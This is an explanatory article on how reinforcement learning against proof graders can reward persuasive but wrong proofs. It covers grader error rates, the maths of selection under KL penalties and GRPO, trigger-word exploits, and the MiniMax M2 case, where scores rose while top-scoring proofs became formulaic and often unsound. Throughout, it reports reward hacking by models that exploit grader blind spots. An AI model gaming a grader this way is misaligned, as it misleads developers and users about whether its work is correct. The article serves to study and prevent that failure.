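# Training against proof graders as a source of persuasive but wrong proofs

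## What does it mean to train a model against a proof grader?

A proof grader reads a mathematical proof and gives it a score. The grader can be a mathematician, a second language model, or a program that checks the logic mechanically. AI developers use these scores to measure how well a language model writes proofs, and also to train the model by making it more likely to write the kind of proof that scored well. This works as long as the grader can tell right proofs from wrong ones. When it can't, training rewards wrong proofs as much as right ones, and with enough training the model might become good at writing wrong proofs that look right.

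### How one false step hides in a proof

A proof is a chain of deductions that leads from accepted facts (axioms, earlier theorems, the assumptions of the problem) to the statement in question. Examples can't replace a proof, because a statement that holds in a million cases may still fail in the next one. Every step has to be valid. If one isn't, the proof gives the reader no reason to believe the conclusion, even though the other steps read just as well.

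*Claim: if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n (for any whole number n).*

1. Suppose that 12 divides n².
2. Since n² = n × n, this means that 12 divides a product of two whole numbers.
3. **Whenever 12 divides a product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them.**
4. Here both of those numbers are n.
5. So 12 divides n.

Line 3 and the claim are both false, because 12 divides 6², which is 36, but does not divide 6. A hurried reader accepts line 3 because it closely resembles a rule that is true for prime numbers. If 12 is replaced with 3 throughout, every line is correct. The layout, tone and order of the steps are identical in both versions, so a reader who relies on those features can't tell which one is correct.

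In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for a single theorem and found that the readers tended to look at surface features. Weber (2008) adds that these students' judgments were at chance level at first and improved once the interviewer's questions made them reflect. In another study that Weber describes, only six of thirteen mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof in real analysis.

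### The training loop

A language model samples its text from a probability distribution, so it can produce different attempts at the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several proofs of one theorem, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely and proofs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with the next problem.

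Suppose the model writes four proofs and the grader gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. A common kind of algorithm compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5, then reinforces the first two proofs equally and discourages the other two. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of algorithm with a language model as the grader. If the second proof contains a mistake like the one in line 3 above and the grader misses it, the algorithm reinforces that mistake as much as the sound argument in the first proof, because it receives only the scores.

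The grader gives proof y of problem x a score r_P(x, y) (P for proxy), while the proof deserves a score r_G(x, y) (G for ground truth). Training raises the average r_P, but the developers want to raise the average r_G. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) spells out the premise they rely on, which is that the two rise together when the proxy is good. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) states that, for proofs in ordinary prose, the grader's errors consequently "become part of the objective".

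A grader can reject a correct proof (a false negative), which discourages a sound argument, or accept a wrong proof (a false positive), which encourages an unsound one. Both errors harm training, but false positives matter more for persuasive wrong proofs.

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is assigned, without doing the intended task. It doesn't require intent, because training will make a habit that arises by accident more common if it scores well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example. A language model has to translate six digits into six pairs of digits using a table, and the grader checks only the last pair. The grader never rejects a correct answer, so it has no false negatives, but it gives full reward to an output with five wrong pairs followed by a correct one.

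### Why the final answer is not enough

For many mathematical problems, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored one, such as 809 or 2n − 2, and give a reward without checking the reasoning. A reward that a program computes is called a verifiable reward, and much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics came from training on such rewards. These rewards seem to make proof graders unnecessary.

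Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why checking the final answer is not enough to grade a proof. First, some problems have no short answer to match. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that, for all sufficiently large odd n, certain digits of nᵏ all exceed a given number. Second, some problems have an answer that tells us little about the reasoning. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. The only such pair is (1, 1), which anyone might guess after trying a few small numbers. The hard part is proving that no other pair works.

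Models quite often reach a right answer through a bad argument, or at least those of 2025 did. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges read the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had scored about the same on answers alone, but when the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

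In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a small model trained with final-answer rewards and sorted its lucky solutions, which reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, into six types. The most common was the unchecked precondition, such as dividing by x without checking whether x could be zero. Other solutions generalised from a few tested cases, or assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral, which happened to be the case that determined the answer. Another type is numerical luck, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the derivation wanders and breaks down, and then the correct value appears with no justification.

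Mang and colleagues think memory of the training data is probably one source of the right answers in miracle steps. They had the model answer each problem without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely guesses. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of lucky solution. An answer-matching program rewards a correct answer equally whether the model recalled it or derived it.

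Larger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 problems for which every right answer from their small model had rested on bad reasoning, so the set is unusually likely to produce unsound solutions. GPT-5 produced 4 unsound solutions out of 29, and o4-mini 12 out of 25. Because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning, a person or a model has to read the argument.

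### Three kinds of grader

| Grader | Cost | What it can grade | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Expert hours | Any proof within the person's field | Overlooks a subtle error; differs from colleagues on borderline cases |
| Model grader (a language model) | From a fraction of a cent to some tens of cents per proof | Any proof in prose | Gives too much credit, above all without a reference solution |
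| Formal checker (a program) | Computing time for the check, plus the work of writing the proof as code | Only proofs in its own formal language | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that nobody meant |

**People.** *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, took 48 expert evaluators more than 1,000 hours. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges spent four weeks grading 5,062 proofs. A modest training run with 10,000 problems and 16 attempts at each produces 160,000 proofs, which would take those 13 judges nearly two and a half years at the same pace.

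Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not fix. The 5% estimate assumes that judges err independently. This is doubtful for persuasive but wrong proofs, because when both judges miss the same subtle error, their agreement counts as evidence that they are reliable.

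On harder material, agreement depends on the question. *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level problems, reports 93.7% agreement on whether the final result was correct and 66.7% on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Mathematicians can also differ over standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one undergraduate calculus argument was valid. However, when Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments, they found a strong consensus on those that used standard methods of inference. The disputes concerned a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

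**Model graders** are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid between $0.0016 and $0.162 per proof in May 2026, depending on the model. At those prices, grading the 160,000 proofs would cost between about $256 and $26,000. Speed also matters because the training loop has to wait for the scores, so the grader used in training is not always the best one available. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small proof-writing model, weighed agreement with human graders against speed and chose a small, fast grader.

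These graders tend to give too much credit. Ma and colleagues compared six models with human experts on the 0–7 olympiad scale. Given only the problem and the proof, all six models scored proofs higher than the experts did, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme removed the bias for the best model, but open problems have neither.

Graders accept some wrong proofs even when they have a reference solution. Grayzel's strictest rule accepts a proof only if three models all pass it, yet human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. Grayzel's figures imply a lower false positive rate, which is the share of *wrong* proofs that the grader accepts, of about 7% (some 45 of 659).

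The difference matters because the share of correct proofs changes with difficulty. In Grayzel's data, about a third of the proofs deserved to pass. If only one attempt in ten were right on harder problems and the graders kept the same error rates, about 44% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A grader that looks strict on a balanced test can therefore give a large part of its rewards to wrong proofs when the problems are hard.

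A high correlation with human marks also doesn't show that a grader is reliable enough to train against. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) correlates with human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but these figures compare the average marks of 14 models. Training uses the mark on each proof, and for individual proofs the paper recommends human verification as well.

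**Formal checkers.** The best known in current AI mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which both theorems and proofs are pieces of code. The user writes the statement in a fixed syntax, then the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be shown. Lean builds a complete logical derivation from these commands, and a small program called the kernel checks it. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a bad proof pass. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares using Mathlib, Lean's library of proved results, to citing a textbook, except that the code must satisfy every condition of the cited theorem. To justify line 3 above, one would have to cite the library's rule about primes and supply a proof that 12 is prime, which is impossible.

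This strictness limits what the kernel can be used to check. Nearly all human mathematics is in prose, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal code as brittle. In 2025 models were also much better at solving problems in prose than in formal code. Dekoninck and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a sample of university competition problems in natural language, while the best formal model they compared solved under 19% of the benchmark. That gap was already closing, since Seed-Prover, a more elaborate private system, had reached 50%. The kernel also does not check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that people had in mind. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) observes that if it does not, a correct and verified proof is mathematically meaningless.

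### The two claims

The worry about training on a grader's verdicts contains two claims:

- **Training finds errors that the grader misses.** The scores rise, and the proofs improve less than the scores suggest, or not at all.
- **Those errors also escape experts.** A mathematician who had no part in the training reads the proof with care and accepts it too.

The claim about graders can be true while the claim about experts is false. For example, a model grader might accept any proof that confidently claims to cover all the cases, while a mathematician would quickly notice a missing one. Researchers can test the claim about graders by comparing the training scores with an expert audit, a check by mathematicians whose verdicts were not used as the reward. The claim about experts is harder to test because the experts' verdicts are in doubt. Researchers need proofs they know to be wrong without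 relying on those verdicts, and they must measure whether experts accept more of the wrong proofs the model writes after training than of those it wrote before.

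## Why would training favour errors that the grader misses?

Suppose a grader scores proofs 1 if it accepts them and 0 if it rejects them, and it accepts every correct proof. A model's attempts at a theorem then fall into three groups: correct, wrong but accepted, and wrong and rejected. Training makes rejected proofs rarer, but it doesn't favour correct proofs over wrong ones that pass, because both score 1. As training goes on, a growing share of the wrong proofs are ones the grader misses.

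How much this matters depends on the numbers, which are easy to work out for an idealised training run.

### What the ideal trained model writes

Developers often maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small β lets the reward dominate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that makes the best possible trade-off:

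*new probability of a proof = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z*

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it applies to verifiable rewards as well as human preferences, since only the source of the reward differs.

A rejected proof has reward 0, so its weight is multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and stays the same. An accepted proof's weight is multiplied by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.5. If the starting model's proofs on a problem are 20% correct, 10% wrong but accepted, and 70% wrong and rejected, the new weights are 1.48, 0.74 and 0.70, or about 51%, 25% and 24% of their sum. As β approaches 0, the factor for accepted proofs grows without limit and the split approaches 67%, 33% and 0%. The table adds a harder problem.

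| Problem | Stage | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Easier | β = 0.5 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Easier | β → 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard | Start | 1% | 5% | 94% | 5% |
| Hard | β = 0.5 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 28% |
| Hard | β → 0 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

On the easier problem, accuracy more than triples, but the errors that remain are the kind the grader misses. Although the grader hasn't changed, it caught seven in eight wrong proofs at the start and catches none in the limit. It then accepts every proof the trained model writes, so its verdict no longer helps distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones.

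On the hard problem, accuracy also rises, from 1% to 17%, but five proofs in six are now wrong and accepted, even though the grader's initial false positive rate is lower there. The result depends on how common accepted errors are relative to correct proofs. If a correct proof has starting probability c and an accepted wrong proof has starting probability w, the share of correct proofs in the limit is c/(c + w). Sampling from the untrained model and discarding everything the grader rejects would give the same share. If c is zero, because the theorem is beyond the model or false, training can reinforce only accepted errors.

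As with reward hacking in general, none of this requires an intent to deceive. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the group-average algorithm from the training loop above follows the same kind of equation as natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread, as resistant bacteria do when exposed to an antibiotic.

The argument also applies to that algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), even though GRPO works by small updates and never computes the formula for the ideal model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty settles at a probability of success above the starting model's, where "success" just means reward 1. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the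 Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

### When accepted errors gain on correct proofs

The easier problem starts with two correct proofs for every accepted error and keeps that ratio after training, because the formula multiplies all accepted proofs by the same factor. The ideal trained model is therefore never less accurate than the starting one. Training can do worse than this ideal only if accepted errors become more common relative to correct proofs, which requires them to be easier to learn or to transfer better between problems.

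Training a real model can make accepted wrong proofs more likely relative to correct ones, because the model doesn't store a separate probability for each proof and every update changes weights that all of its proofs share. The smallest example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* has one response of each kind, an adjustable score for each, and plain gradient ascent on the reward with no KL penalty. If w and c are the probabilities of the accepted wrong response and the accepted correct one, the logarithm of w/c changes at the rate (1 − c − w)(w − c), so the more common of the two pulls further ahead.

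Under these equations, by the time the grader accepts 99% of proofs, the easier problem in the table reaches about 92% correct proofs and 7% accepted errors, much better than the ideal. The hard problem reaches 0.6% correct proofs and 98.4% accepted errors, so the model is less accurate than at the start, when 1% of its proofs were correct.

Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern in GRPO, where the solution that was most likely at the start comes to dominate the others that count as good. The result therefore depends on whether the accepted errors are alike. If the 5% on the hard problem consists of ten unrelated fallacies at 0.5% each, the single correct argument at 1% is the most likely accepted proof and should dominate, but one reusable fallacy at 5% would beat it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* presents its example as an illustration of a mechanism and doesn't claim that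 every neural network behaves this way.

For models with shared weights, the paper derives a general condition. For each of the three groups, take the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that group more likely. Call these directions C (correct), E (accepted errors) and R (rejected), and let q be the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Under gradient ascent, q grows exactly when

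(E − C) · (C − R) + q |E − C|² > 0.

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training favours them more as they become more common. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when continuing the change that turns rejected proofs into correct ones would turn correct proofs into accepted errors. For example, suppose correct proofs differ from rejected ones mainly in naming every case. An update towards naming every case also makes proofs that name every case but prove none of them more likely.

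The paper tested the condition on a toy problem with known features, in which the grader initially accepts two thirds of responses. With the settings of the main runs, the condition initially holds exactly when q is above one quarter. When accepted errors made up 10% of accepted responses, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell while reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

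Another run kept the share at 30% and changed only the *rejected* responses. Making them more like the correct responses brought the decline forward, and making them more like the accepted errors prevented it. So graders with the same error rates can be harmless or harmful, depending on which responses the failures they catch resemble. In mathematics, an honest failed attempt may well resemble a correct proof, with the same plan and one visible gap. That would be the harmful case, but the toy problem can't show whether real failed proofs are like that.

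The paper runs the same test on a language model with a digit-translation task in which the grader checks only the last of six pairs. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model was Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If the share of accepted answers that were correct had stayed the same, correctness would have risen to about 44%.

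A likely explanation is that copying works the same way on every prompt, whereas a correct translation takes six separate look-ups. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and it makes hacking unusually easy because the researchers planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it. It shows that the ratio can collapse within 320 sampled responses, but not how often this happens with proofs.

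*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a monitor relying only on the training log cannot tell whether some accepted responses were wrong, because everything the developers can log (prompts, responses, rewards, updates) would be identical if all of them were correct. A KL penalty doesn't help much either, because it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

Outside information does help. When the researchers revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted responses, an average of 72 labels per run, and used those labels to counter the errors, correctness reached 95.2%. However, the labels were perfect, and mathematicians reading difficult proofs can't be expected to match that.

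### The precedent from reward models

The problem predates proof graders. In training from human feedback, the grader is usually a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model optimises too hard against a reward model. To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead, and tracked the gold score as training moved the language model away from its starting point. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined.

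*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve for the gold score as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The paper found that the curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

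Under the 0/1 ideal, accuracy only rises as β shrinks. A reward model, however, gives scores on a continuous scale, and if a persuasive error scores slightly higher than a correct answer, accuracy can rise and then fall. If correct proofs in the easier problem score 0.9 (perhaps because the grader marks them down for terseness) and accepted errors score 1, the same formula gives 54% correct at β = 0.2, 42% at β = 0.1 and 21% at β = 0.05. The model starts at 20% correct and improves at first, but its accuracy then falls towards zero as β shrinks further.

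Many model graders award partial marks, so unlike graders that only accept or reject, they can score a wrong proof slightly higher than a correct one. This small difference is harmless under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation it determines which proof the model learns to write.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

Rad and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They describe a grader by J, the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Their equations predict that wrong solutions die out if J is positive, with the grader's errors only slowing the process, and take over if J is negative. In their experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, the results switched from improvement to decline at J = 0, as predicted. The grader on the easier problem starts with a J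 of 0.875, so their theory predicts that training against it should end with 100% correct solutions, but the table shows 67%.

The two results differ in what they assume about the errors. Rad and colleagues assume that a wrong solution has a new chance of passing each time the model submits it. With a false positive rate of 12.5%, every wrong proof then earns 0.125 on average, and training favours correct proofs because they earn 1. In the table, one wrong proof in eight earns 1 every time and the other seven earn nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats errors as random and uses the error rates to correct the training updates. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies the tests used to grade code, describes their natural false positives as "per-task and persistent", meaning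 that the same wrong program passes every time.

Model graders of proofs probably lie somewhere in between. The formula still applies if one replaces the reward with f, the chance that the grader accepts a particular proof. If one fallacy passes 90% of the time and another passes 30% of the time, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e⁶, or about 400. A correct proof that always passes gains on the first fallacy by a factor of only 2.7. Training therefore favours the errors that the grader misses most often, even if the grader sometimes catches them. Checking each proof several times would lower the score of an error that passes by luck, but not of one that the grader always misses.

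Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately damaged a perfect grader in various ways. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed where it ended. Then they made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with the undamaged grader. With "python" it fell to 0.6%. (These figures are from Gupta and Joshi.)

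The words "Certainly" and "python" don't in themselves make a sum wrong. The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it learned to write code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true quality of the outputs that contain a trigger, relative to other attempts. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with poor answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones. The plateau occurs because once the grader accepts every attempt, none scores above average and the learning signal disappears.

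The same thing could happen in proofs. A phrase like "by a standard compactness argument" occurs in many good proofs, so training might first spread it along with the good mathematics and later reward it in place of the mathematics. But Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic, with errors they had designed themselves. Gupta and Joshi add that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. There is fairly good evidence that random errors are less dangerous than exploitable ones, but these experiments do not show what share of a proof grader's errors are exploitable.

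### Where the argument fails

The selection argument assumes that the model sometimes writes wrong proofs that pass the grader, and that these can compete with correct ones. This could be false in several ways.

For most accepted proofs to be correct, the grader's false positive rate must be low compared with the model's rate of correct proofs. This is difficult to achieve on hard problems. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the grader can accept only about one in 900 wrong proofs if nine out of ten accepted proofs are to be correct. The strictest panel in Grayzel's tests accepted about one in fifteen. On a problem that the model already solves half the time, a false positive rate of 11% would be low enough.

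Even then, Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely from a very low initial rate. In another test, their grader accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum. Restricting it to answers on one side of the sum halved the range of accepted errors, but training ended worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

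**Training may miss an exploit because the model never samples it.** In the formula, a proof that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever reward it would earn. Rad and colleagues note that, in their equations, training can reweight what the model already does but can't create a solution from nothing. In practice, training can also miss an exploit that is possible but too rare to turn up in the samples. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in model graders. Six were exploited after between 68 and 478 training steps, and the other two never were. Rare triggers can also die out, as happened in experiments by Egashira and colleagues when the trigger went with worse answers than average.

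Developers can't rely for long on the model never sampling an exploit, because a stronger model or a longer run samples more kinds of proof. And if the model never samples a correct proof, as one would expect on an open problem, an exploit has no correct proof to compete with for reward.

**Correct proofs are easier to find than accepted errors.** In the easier problem under gradient ascent, correct proofs started ahead and their lead grew. In a real example from code, an audit found that 25–28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public coding benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which the audit prompted, tested whether training would exploit such gaps in a preregistered experiment. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the model did not produce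 more accepted errors over 800 steps.

This is the best evidence here against a simple version of the argument, because the errors were natural, persistent and available from the start. But the tasks were basic programming exercises, for which a correct program may be as easy to write as a wrong one that passes the tests. The result may not carry over to olympiad problems, let alone research mathematics.

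Under a 0/1 reward, "I could not prove this" earns the same as a rejected proof, so the model loses nothing by submitting a doubtful argument. Partial reward for admitting failure discourages this, but only for errors that the grader usually catches. If an admission earns 0.3, the model does better to admit failure than to submit an argument that passes one time in eight, which earns 0.125 on average. A proof with an error that the grader always misses still earns 1. An admission would have to earn 1 to match it, and the model could then get full reward on every problem without proving anything.

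## What happened when a proof-writing model was trained against a model grader?

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 language models to write olympiad proofs, with another language model as the grader. The scores rose, but many of the top-scoring proofs were wrong or incomplete. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong and how the training was changed for the next model, M3. This case is closer to the worry about proof graders than the experiments with arithmetic and code are, because the model wrote full proofs and nobody planted the errors.

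### Rising scores and changing proofs

The M2 grader was a single language model that followed a marking scheme for each problem, and its score was the reward. According to MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a shorter account on the company's website, the training metrics at first seemed to keep improving while the proofs became longer and more alike. Their visible text grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%, and 70–80% adopted a standard layout with numbered "Step" headings and a "Verification" section.

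None of these changes makes a proof wrong, and a longer proof may be more complete. MiniMax thinks that long proofs scored well because they are more likely to contain the terms in the marking scheme, and that the layout made them look like standard answers. To check whether the mathematics had also improved, the researchers compared the rewards with marks from a second grader not used in training.

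The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 from the training grader and at most 0.3 from the second grader rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. MiniMax calls this a false positive rate, but it is a share of all proofs, not only wrong ones. Some of the increase would occur even if correct proofs were increasing just as fast, as they do on the easier problem in the earlier table. The increase shows that the model wrote more proofs with errors that the training grader missed, but not that these proofs displaced correct ones.

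The best-known figures come from a smaller check, in which Chen and colleagues had the second grader mark 30 top-scoring proofs from training steps 200 to 250. It rated 5 correct (17%), 15 partially correct (50%) and 10 incorrect (33%). Its average mark was 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training grader. If the correct proofs got 1 and the incorrect ones about 0.1, the partially correct ones averaged about 0.7. Those proofs probably had real content and a gap, so the 83% not rated correct were probably not all worthless.

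The sample is small, at 30 proofs. If they were drawn at random from the top-scoring proofs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 34% for the share that were correct and 19% to 51% for the share that were incorrect. Even if 34% were correct, about two thirds of the top scores were undeserved by the second grader's standard. The proofs were selected for their high scores, so these figures don't measure how good the model's proofs were overall. The proofs also all come from late in the run, so a grader that was too lenient from the start could produce the same result without any effect of training. Only the rise from 2.9% to 8.0% is evidence against that explanation.

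The second grader was probably another language model. Chen and colleagues call it an "independent expert judge", which sounds like a mathematician, but they also write that it was "prompted" with the problem, a reference solution and the marking scheme, and MiniMax calls it an "oracle scorer". If it was a model, the comparison was between two model graders and was not an audit by human experts.

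### What the accepted errors looked like

The paper prints four of the wrong proofs. Each got full marks from the training grader and at most 0.1 from the second grader.

One problem asks whether tiles of a shape "shown in the figure" can cover two rectangular floors evenly, but the figure was missing from the text. The model assumed the shape was a 2 × 2 square because that gave different answers for the two floors, as one would expect from a competition problem. It dismissed the other shapes with the phrase "checked via dual-colorings and system analysis" but showed no such analysis. Nobody could have solved the problem as stated, so any full mark was necessarily a mistake.

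Another problem involves a game where one player moves a token towards the edge of a grid while the other deletes points on the edge. The model's proof counts the edge points the token can reach on a given turn and states that the other player can delete more than that. The hard part of the problem is showing that one plan of deletions works against every route the token might take, and the proof never does this.

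The other two examples are more revealing, because the second grader got the mathematics wrong as well. In a Russian olympiad problem, a natural number n is *unlucky* if it can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with x and y greater than 1. In the version given in AoPS's *2010 All-Russian Olympiad* (2019), students only had to decide whether there are finitely or infinitely many unlucky numbers. The model correctly answered "infinitely many". But in its proof, it claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky and, without giving an argument, asserted that substituting and simplifying "leads to contradictions".

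The second grader rejected this proof and gave 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but the right-hand side is 8. In fact, 9 is unlucky, because the equation rearranges to (3y − x)(3y + x) = 8, whose only solution in positive whole numbers is x = y = 1, which makes the original denominator zero. The model's claim is also true for 25, 49, 81, 121 and 169. It first fails at 225, which equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). Testing the first six cases would therefore not have revealed the error, though a careful reader would still have noticed that the argument was missing.

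The last example is Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO. Six boxes in a row hold one coin each. One kind of move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box, and the other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether the last box can end up with exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins and the others with none. The model answered yes, but its proof relied on an unproved claim that a weighted total of the coins can be adjusted to any value.

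The second grader marked this down partly because it wrongly took the correct answer to be no. Its reasoning relied on a certain weighted sum of the coins staying the same modulo 2011 under both kinds of move, but moving a coin out of the first box changes that sum by 3. Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem for the olympiad, proves in *A problem from IMO 2010* that the target can be reached. The moves can build up a tower of powers of 2 larger than the target, then discard coins one at a time until a quarter of the target is left, and then double that twice.

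Chen and colleagues repeat both of the second grader's mistakes in their own discussion. The low marks were justified, because neither proof establishes what it claims. But the second grader's marks are not ground truth, so the 17% could be too high or too low. Chen and colleagues also report that this grader had a reference solution, so for the coin problem either the reference was wrong or the grader did not follow it. This is a small case of wrong mathematics getting past human readers, though nothing suggests that training against a grader caused it.

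The M2 run is good evidence that training finds errors the grader misses. It doesn't test the claim about experts, since mathematicians apparently did not mark the 30 proofs. MiniMax writes that the unproved assertions "are easy to catch in human inspection", which counts against that claim, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. The printed proofs are consistent with this impression, because a reader can point to the place in each where the argument is missing.

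### A grader built for few false positives

MiniMax concluded that a grader used for training should above all have few false positives, even if it then rejects more correct proofs. The company considered the approach of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which the model learns to check its own proofs, but judged that its models were not yet good enough at checking. For M3 it used external frontier models instead, arranged in four layers:

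1. Fixed rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as extremely long ones.
2. A language model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that layout and stock phrases earn less.
3. Three graders with different set-ups mark the rewritten proof. They draw on two different models, and they work both with a marking scheme and without one, in which case they have to find the errors unaided.
4. The lowest of the scores becomes the reward.

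Suppose each of the three graders misses a certain error 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time, but if each also rejects 10% of correct proofs, together they reject 27%. If the three share a blind spot, the error passes every time, just as it would with one grader. Using two models and two ways of marking should make shared blind spots rarer, but frontier models learn from much of the same text, so all three probably miss the error well over 0.8% of the time.

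In the rewriting step, a model that tidies up a proof might also fill in a gap. MiniMax had a similar problem when M3 itself checked proofs, because a model can supply the missing steps of an unfinished argument. Instructing the checker to separate what the proof contains from what the checker has inferred brought some of the largest gains.

The reward was still a continuous score, which gives the model something to learn from when every attempt is only partly right. As the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 1 showed, small differences in such scores can push a model towards errors under strong optimisation. MiniMax therefore skips any group of attempts with nearly equal scores, reasoning that the differences are probably noise. This helps only when all the scores in a group are close. If a persuasive error scored slightly above a correct proof and a third attempt scored much lower, training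 would still favour the error.

The researchers also began to monitor training with nine signals, including proof length, repeated openings, phrases that skip over steps, and the gap between training and evaluation scores. Chen and colleagues argue that a benchmark score alone isn't enough to distinguish a real improvement from reward hacking.

### Training M3 to find and repair errors

The layered grader wrote a critique of every proof it marked, and MiniMax reused these critiques to train a model to find errors. The model earned 70% of its reward for listing the same errors as the layered grader and 30% for reaching a similar verdict. Most of the reward depends on naming the errors because a model that learned only to predict the verdict could do well by judging a proof on its appearance.

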